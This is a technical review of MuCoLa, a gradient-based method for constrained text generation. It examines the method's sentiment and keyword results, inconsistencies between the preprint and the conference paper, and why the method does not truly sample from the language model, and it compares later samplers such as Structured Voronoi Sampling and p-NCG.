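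The two-classifier figures for 50 tokens are probably wrong. In both versions of the paper, they match the 12-token figures on all three classifiers (94.0%, 91.3% and 94.7%) and on perplexity (29.4), which is very unlikely to be a coincidence. The preprint's grammar and diversity scores do differ between the two lengths. The repeated figures probably belong to the 12-token texts, because every other version of MuCoLa had a perplexity below 29 at 50 tokens. If so, the accuracy of MuCoLa's strongest version on longer texts is unknown.

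The preprint also tested negative sentiment, where MuCoLa did worse. At 20 tokens, the third classifier labelled 14.7% of MuCoLa's texts positive, whether it used two classifiers or the "This is terrible" constraint, compared with 3.5% for DExperts and zero for GeDi. The preprint says that only DExperts beat MuCoLa, but GeDi did too. At 50 tokens, MuCoLa's best result was 18.7%, against 0.5% for DExperts and zero for GeDi. MuCoLa had lower perplexity than either.

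More than 95% of MuCoLa's texts met their constraint according to the model that defined it, so the search was not the main cause of these failures. The outside classifiers rejected a larger share of the texts, so some must have satisfied the constraint model without being clearly negative, which is a known weakness of gradient methods.

The conference version leaves out the negative results and makes a stronger claim. Kumar and colleagues called the results "competitive" in the preprint's abstract, but in the published abstract they reported significant improvements over the baselines for sentiment control and the other tasks. For sentiment, the numbers support that claim only for short positive texts, and mostly in perplexity.

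### Including required words

MuCoLa's keyword results improved most between the preprint and the conference paper. In CommonGen, a benchmark of everyday words, a method has to generate a text of at most 40 tokens containing four or five given words, such as "dog", "frisbee", "catch" and "throw". The preprint reported that 93.8% of MuCoLa's outputs contained every required word, and the conference paper reported 99.7%. The figure was 94.5% for COLD and 91.0% for NeuroLogic, a form of beam search designed for required words.

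Between the versions, Kumar and colleagues replaced the plain distance in the keyword constraint with the penalty that takes neighbouring tokens into account, and updated the multipliers every 20 iterations instead of every 10. Either change could have contributed to the improvement.

The comparison figures came from the COLD paper and do not measure quite the same thing as MuCoLa's. COLD's 94.5% was originally the average share of required words present, which is easier to achieve than having all of them present, so MuCoLa's 99.7% is more impressive. NeuroLogic's average of 3.30 required words per output and its 91% figure can't both describe a test with four or five required words per text, because 3.30 out of at least four is at most 82.5%.

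Human raters gave MuCoLa's texts 2.29 for fluency on a three-point scale, between NeuroLogic's 2.53 and COLD's 2.07. The scores for NeuroLogic and COLD came from an earlier round of ratings, so small differences mean little. But the order fits the examples, in which MuCoLa often used the required words in text that didn't make sense. Its text for the frisbee set opened with "The first dog to catch a throw from the frisbee".

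MuCoLa looked better on perplexity, scoring 31.48 in the preprint against 54.98 for COLD. However, MuCoLa produced up to nine candidates for each set of words, from three lengths and three restarts, and Kumar and colleagues kept the one with the lowest perplexity that contained all the words. They used GPT-2 XL to measure perplexity both for this choice and for the final score. GPT-2 XL also generated part of many texts, because they used it to continue the shorter ones from left to right. In a 40-token text that began with ten tokens from MuCoLa, three quarters was ordinary GPT-2 output.

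The second keyword test used ROC, a collection of short stories, with five required words and up to 90 tokens. The main comparison was with K2T, which raises the probability of the required words during left-to-right decoding. K2T achieved 100% coverage with a perplexity of 48.8. MuCoLa reached 96% coverage with a perplexity of 30.06 in the preprint, and 100% with 29.4 in the conference version. Again, MuCoLa generated at most the first 40 tokens, because longer runs became repetitive, and the language model generated the rest. MuCoLa's output was still more repetitive than K2T's, scoring 3.5 against 1.5 on the preprint's measure of repetition.

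The conference paper adds a translation test with required terminology, in which MuCoLa inserted the terms without reducing translation quality. This test complements the other two because a translation has to keep the meaning of its source, so MuCoLa can't change the subject to fit in an awkward word.

The preprint instead tested summarising news articles with a required name in the summary. It gives selected examples, some with errors, but no scores. One article reported that Ivory Coast had won the 2015 African Cup of Nations and that Morocco had withdrawn as host. When MuCoLa had to mention "CAS", the Court of Arbitration for Sport, the summary did so but also said that Morocco had won. A keyword constraint checks only that the word appears, and the language model's probability does little to prevent false statements around it.

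### Combining constraints that conflict

MuCoLa's main claimed advantage was that it could combine any constraints, so Kumar and colleagues also tested conflicting pairs. They used the two sentiment classifiers and a single keyword to require positive text containing a word usually associated with negative sentiment, or the reverse. MuCoLa failed about 90% of the time.

Kumar and colleagues attributed this to the constraints being incompatible in most cases. Some may have been, for a given prompt and a text of fixed length. But people often write such sentences, and MuCoLa sometimes managed it too, for example by recommending a book to "any monster or horror fan". The difficulty may be that a classifier reacts to the word "monster" almost regardless of context, so the sentiment gradient pushes the word out while the keyword gradient pulls it back in. The search would then have to change several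 other words at once to satisfy both constraints, and any partial change may score worse than none.

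## Does MuCoLa sample from the language model, and what do later samplers do instead?

Strictly speaking, MuCoLa does not sample from the language model. Its noise schedule and its rule for choosing an output both favour the most probable texts over a representative selection, and its projection step removes the guarantee that Langevin dynamics would otherwise provide. Samplers that replace the projection have done much better in tests on GPT-2, and several other methods do not work in embedding space.

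### The argument for sampling

Kumar and colleagues call MuCoLa's output a sample from P because Langevin dynamics produces each text with probability proportional to exp(−E), and exp(−E) equals P once the multipliers fall to zero.

However, the energy at the end of a run does not determine how often a program produces each text. A program that always returned the same polite sentence would also end with an energy of −log P, because every text has that energy once the multipliers are zero. To sample from P, a program has to produce each text in proportion to its probability under P over many runs, and whether it does so depends on the whole search.

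A user who wants non-toxic text also needs a slightly different target from P, namely P restricted to the texts that pass the classifier, with their probabilities rescaled to sum to one. With the multipliers at zero, a search that really sampled from P would sometimes reach toxic text, and the energy would then no longer equal −log P.

### Noise as temperature

Without projection, and with very small steps and unlimited time, MuCoLa's update would reach each point in embedding space with a probability proportional to

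exp(−E/β)

The noise strength β therefore acts as a temperature. At β = 1 the formula gives exp(−E), as Kumar and colleagues intend. But MuCoLa's β falls below 1 after about 35 iterations and stays at 0.05 for most of a full run. At β = 0.05, the ratio between the probabilities of any two texts is raised to the 20th power. If one text is twice as probable as another, a correct sampler produces it twice as often, but at this setting it would appear about a million times as often.

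Kumar and colleagues write that the process converges to a sample from exp(−E) as β falls to zero. But reducing β lowers the temperature, which is simulated annealing, a standard technique for finding the single lowest-energy solution. Kumar and colleagues took the range of β from Song and Ermon's 2019 work on generating images. Song and Ermon blur the distribution of images with varying amounts of noise and sample from each blurred version at the ordinary temperature, so reducing the noise brings the sampler closer to the real distribution. MuCoLa doesn't blur its energy function, so reducing β only lowers the temperature.

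This calculation describes an ideal search, but real runs are too short to match it. The noise drops so fast that the text probably settles near whichever good solution it has reached. Different runs can settle near different solutions, which would explain why MuCoLa still produces varied texts. Kumar and colleagues found that nearly all of this variety came from the noise rather than the starting tokens.

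The choice of output adds a further bias. The algorithm in the paper's appendix returns the most probable text that met the constraints at any point in the run. Even if the search visited each text with the correct frequency, this rule would discard the less probable texts that make up most of a fair sample. The stopping rule used in the experiments adds less bias because it chooses by probability only when no text has settled.

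The repetitive, low-perplexity texts at 50 tokens are what we would expect if MuCoLa were searching for the most probable text. The toxicity test fits this explanation less well, because MuCoLa's perplexity there was slightly higher than GPT-2's. That doesn't rule out a search, since a search can favour probable texts without finding the most probable ones.

### Why projection breaks the guarantee

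Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) methods draw samples by making a long sequence of random moves. Such a chain converges to a target distribution π if it can eventually get from any text to any other, without falling into a fixed cycle, and if π stays unchanged when every text makes one move. The usual way to ensure the latter is the Metropolis–Hastings rule, which accepts a proposed move from x to x′ with probability

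min(1, π(x′) q(x | x′) / (π(x) q(x′ | x)))

Here q(x′ | x) is the probability of proposing x′ from x. When the rule rejects a move, the chain stays at x for another step. Suppose text A should appear two thirds of the time and text B one third, and the chain is as likely to propose B from A as A from B. Without the rule, it would spend half its time on each. The rule accepts every move from B to A but only half of those from A to B, so the chain spends twice as long on A as on B.

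MuCoLa accepts every move, so its Langevin dynamics are uncorrected. Uncorrected dynamics can still come close to their target when the energy is smooth and the steps are small, but Amini, Du and Cotterell (2023), in *Structured Voronoi Sampling*, object that projection invalidates the procedure because it is neither reversible nor volume-preserving. This family of samplers relies on both properties. Projection sends every vector near a token to the same point, so the step can't be run backwards, and a whole region of space is reduced to zero volume.

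Du, Amini and colleagues (2024) add a more basic objection in *Principled Gradient-based Markov Chain Monte Carlo for Text Generation*. MuCoLa moves using only the gradients at real tokens, which do not determine the tokens' energies. Suppose there are two tokens, at −1 and 1 on a line, and the energy is flat around each. The gradient is zero at both, so MuCoLa jumps in either direction equally often and spends half its time on each, whatever the difference in energy. If the energies differ by 5, it should spend e⁵, or about 148, times as long on the lower-energy token.

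Adding the Metropolis–Hastings rule to MuCoLa would correct its sampling, but the rule requires q(x′ | x), the probability that a noisy step from x lands closer to x′ than to any other token. Computing this probability means integrating a bell curve over an irregular region with as many dimensions as the embedding. Du and colleagues found that the best approximation algorithms barely worked beyond 100 dimensions, and GPT-2's embeddings have around a thousand.

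### Giving each token a region

In Structured Voronoi Sampling, Amini and colleagues divide embedding space into Voronoi cells, one for each token. A token's cell contains the points closer to it than to any other token, and the token's probability is spread over that cell. The search moves through this continuous space without projecting back onto tokens, and the cell it is in at each position determines the token there.

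The search keeps its exact position, so small steps that MuCoLa's projection would undo add up until the search crosses a cell boundary. The language model still receives only the embeddings of real tokens, because the method computes gradients at the centre of the cell.

Energy jumps at the boundary between cells, so Amini and colleagues use a form of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which treats the current text as a moving particle with a random momentum. Let r be the part of the momentum pointing across the boundary and ΔU the rise in energy on the other side. If r² is greater than 2ΔU, the particle crosses and its momentum in that direction falls to √(r² − 2ΔU). Otherwise it bounces back. With r = 2, a particle can cross into a cell with 1.5 units more energy, which reduces r to 1, but it bounces off a rise of 3 units. Amini and colleagues prove that, with a Metropolis–Hastings check, this procedure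 has the correct target distribution.

Amini and colleagues first tested the Voronoi sampler on a vocabulary of four tokens at the corners of a square. It matched the known probabilities better than MuCoLa did, especially when one token was much more probable than the rest. With only 100 iterations, MuCoLa produced the most probable token too rarely. They ran MuCoLa at a constant β of 1, so the test isolates the effect of the projection from that of cooling, which would make the most probable token appear too often.

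They then sampled restaurant reviews from a fine-tuned GPT-2 without any constraint. MuCoLa's texts had roughly similar perplexities to texts generated from left to right, which come from the correct distribution by construction. But even without cooling, MuCoLa produced too many typical texts and too few unusual ones. The Voronoi sampler covered the unusual ones better.

The main task was to generate 20-token restaurant reviews with GPT-2, each for one of seven types of food, such as Italian or Japanese. A second task was to generate positive text. A separate classifier judged success, and diversity in the table is the share of distinct three-token sequences.

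| Method | Topic: success | Perplexity | Diversity | Sentiment: success | Perplexity | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 12% | 5.1 | 0.67 | 55% | 21.3 | 0.71 |
| FUDGE | 30% | 5.6 | 0.65 | 57% | 24.3 | 0.70 |
| MuCoLa, fixed weight | 58% | 33.1 | 0.51 | 66% | 85.7 | 0.53 |
| Langevin dynamics on Voronoi cells | 91% | 14.3 | 0.51 | 82% | 26.8 | 0.41 |
| Structured Voronoi Sampling | 92% | 13.9 | 0.49 | 84% | 32.7 | 0.41 |

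The Voronoi sampler succeeded far more often than MuCoLa and produced more predictable text, though its texts were less diverse, particularly on sentiment. It took 84 seconds per batch, compared with 30 for MuCoLa and 10 for FUDGE.

These results do not show that a valid sampler writes better text. Plain Langevin dynamics on the same Voronoi cells, without the reflections, did almost as well, at 91% and 82%, and took about as long as MuCoLa. Most of the gain therefore came from replacing projection with cells. Amini and colleagues acknowledge that their text experiments left out the Metropolis–Hastings correction and assumed that all cells have equal volume, so the sampler they ran on text lacked the guarantee they proved.

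Amini and colleagues also tested only a simplified version of MuCoLa, with a fixed classifier weight of 2 and no thresholds or moving multipliers. Its success rate ranged from 30% for Chinese food to 95% for fast food, and its average perplexity ranged from about 5 for fast food to 88 for French. They observed that its text was either fluent but off topic or on topic but less fluent. MuCoLa's multipliers are meant to correct this imbalance, so the full method might have done better.

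### Measuring the error exactly

Du and colleagues, who include all three developers of the Voronoi method, measured MuCoLa's error without relying on samples. They built a toy language model with two tokens, −1 and +1, and five positions arranged in a ring. Its energy is

U(x) = −0.42 × (x₁x₂ + x₂x₃ + x₃x₄ + x₄x₅ + x₅x₁)

so texts are more probable when neighbouring tokens match. There are only 32 possible texts. Du and colleagues could therefore write down the probability that MuCoLa moves from any text to any other, and calculate how often each text would appear in an endless run.

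With the step size chosen for MuCoLa in this model, and again with β = 1, a token that differs from both neighbours has about a 38% chance of changing in one update, compared with about 9% for a token that matches both. MuCoLa therefore favours matching neighbours, as it should, but nothing ensures that it favours them by exactly the right amount.

MuCoLa's long-run distribution was fairly close to the correct one for a range of step sizes, but it was not exact for any of them. A sampler modelled on COLD was far off, based on an estimate from a million samples. COLD's problem is different because it runs Langevin dynamics over a continuous space that includes inputs matching no real token, and the energies of those inputs affect the result. Du and colleagues suggest that MuCoLa's smaller error may explain why it outperforms COLD on real text.

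The toy model's energy is a simple quadratic function, so it can't show how large MuCoLa's error is on real text. Du and colleagues also ran MuCoLa on GPT-2 and compared the average energy of its texts with that of 2,000 ordinary GPT-2 samples. MuCoLa's average energy fell at first and then settled at the wrong level, whereas Du and colleagues' own samplers reached the right one. This mismatch shows that MuCoLa doesn't sample from GPT-2's distribution, although matching the average doesn't prove that the other samplers do.

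They also criticised the Voronoi method. It is exact in the toy model because the two tokens' cells are mirror images. In a real embedding table the cells differ in size and shape, and correcting for this requires the same integral that prevents MuCoLa from being repaired. Assuming equal cells makes the computation possible but changes the target distribution.

### Choosing among real tokens

Du and colleagues' solution is to propose real tokens directly. MuCoLa's noisy step makes tokens near its expected landing point more likely, and one can get the same effect by scoring every token in the vocabulary and drawing one according to the scores. Their sampler, p-NCG, proposes a new text x′ with probability

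q(x′ | x) ∝ exp(−½ ∇U(x) · (x′ − x) − ‖x′ − x‖ₚᵖ / (2α))

The first term favours tokens that are expected to lower the energy, based on the gradient. This estimate is reliable only near the current token, so the second term penalises distant tokens. A larger step size α weakens the penalty. The formula treats each position separately, so q is easy to compute: normalising it takes only a sum over the vocabulary at each position. The Metropolis–Hastings rule can then correct the remaining errors.

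Du and colleagues prove that, for quadratic energies like the toy model's, the uncorrected sampler approaches the right distribution as the step size α shrinks. But they also prove that the time it needs grows exponentially in 1/α, because the chain almost always proposes the text it already has.

p-NCG can change many tokens at once, as MuCoLa does, but this turned out to be useful mainly at the beginning. Once a sentence had taken shape, it proposed changing at most one token at a time, and about 15% of its proposals changed nothing. Du and colleagues therefore switch at that point to a second sampler, Gibbs with Langevin, which picks one position and always proposes a different token there. Their finding weakens the case for revising every word at once. A sampler does need to be able to return to any word, but near the end it can do so one word at a time.

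On the restaurant task, 96% of p-NCG's outputs were about the right food, with a perplexity of 6.8. Combining both samplers raised this to 99% and lowered perplexity to 5.2, close to unconstrained GPT-2's 5.1. Unlike MuCoLa and the Voronoi sampler, the combination achieved control with almost no loss of fluency. Its diversity on three-token sequences was also close to GPT-2's (0.68 against 0.67), although it used fewer distinct words.

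This is the best evidence that correct sampling helps, but it comes from 140 short texts per method in a narrow domain. The MuCoLa scores are the same as in the Voronoi paper, so they again come from the version with a fixed weight. Du and colleagues also did not run their samplers on this task without the correction, so the benefit of correct sampling can't be separated from that of better proposals. They note that a correct sampler does not necessarily produce better text, since an incorrect one can have useful biases.

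Their samplers also give up MuCoLa's self-adjusting multipliers. They use a fixed weight of 1.25 on the classifier, whereas a MuCoLa user sets a threshold and the multipliers adjust automatically. One can't simply add these multipliers to their samplers, because the Metropolis–Hastings guarantee assumes a fixed target, and every change in a multiplier changes the target.

### Uses and alternatives since then

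Fu and colleagues kept more of MuCoLa when they adapted it to write secure code, including the gradient search over embeddings, though they wrote their own energy function. Judging a whole text suits code because a half-finished program that has not checked a user's input may still do so later. Their constraints were phrases that a programmer with basic security training could supply, such as the name of a safe function or a check that an index is within an array's bounds.

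Their main results, however, came from Constrained Beam Sampling, which generates programs left to right. It is a version of beam search that forces some partial programs to include required phrases and blocks forbidden ones. It increased the share of programs that were both correct and secure for all six open models tested, which had between 2.7 and 34 billion parameters. Each of these models then outperformed GPT-4, which used ordinary sampling. When a constraint is just a phrase, inserting it directly is simpler than searching for it with gradients.

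BOLT and Discrete Auto-regressive Biasing, the two faster methods mentioned earlier, also return to left-to-right generation but keep the repeated revision. Both add adjustable biases to the language model's scores, generate a complete text, evaluate it, and adjust the biases before generating again. BOLT adjusts the biases by gradient descent. Discrete Auto-regressive Biasing uses gradients to sample them over real tokens, much as Du and colleagues do. Fluency depends less on the search because the language model generates each word based on the previous ones.

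*C3TG* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2025) revises text without gradients. It first generates a draft by combining the next-token probabilities of several versions of Llama 2, each fine-tuned for one attribute, such as an emotion or a style. Classifiers then score the draft, and an energy function measures how far each attribute is from its target and how much the last revision disturbed the others. A language model turns these scores into instructions such as "slightly raise humor", and the system rewrites the text to follow them. Like MuCoLa, C3TG scores the whole text with an energy function and revises it repeatedly, but it does not update embeddings, add random noise to the search or aim to sample from a given distribution.

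Li and colleagues used MuCoLa as a baseline for writing stories with several attributes. On a collection of short everyday stories, attribute accuracy was 28% for MuCoLa, 24% for COLD, 37% for BOLT, 90% for C3TG and 89% for prompting a language model with a plain instruction. The main text of the paper does not say which language model MuCoLa used, so its gap with C3TG and prompting may be due as much to the model as to the method. C3TG barely improved on prompting in this test, but it had a clearer advantage when attributes conflicted. When asked for both fear and joy at set strengths, it missed its targets by 0.08 on average, compared with 0.19 for prompting. Li and colleagues did not include MuCoLa in that comparison.

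None of these experiments shows that embedding-space sampling works on current large models. Amini, Du and their colleagues used GPT-2, and the largest model known to have been used with MuCoLa in the work covered here is StarCoder2-3B, which has three billion parameters. Users could compute the necessary gradients for larger open models, but each model would need its own classifiers and step sizes. Users can't compute gradients for models that companies offer only through an API.
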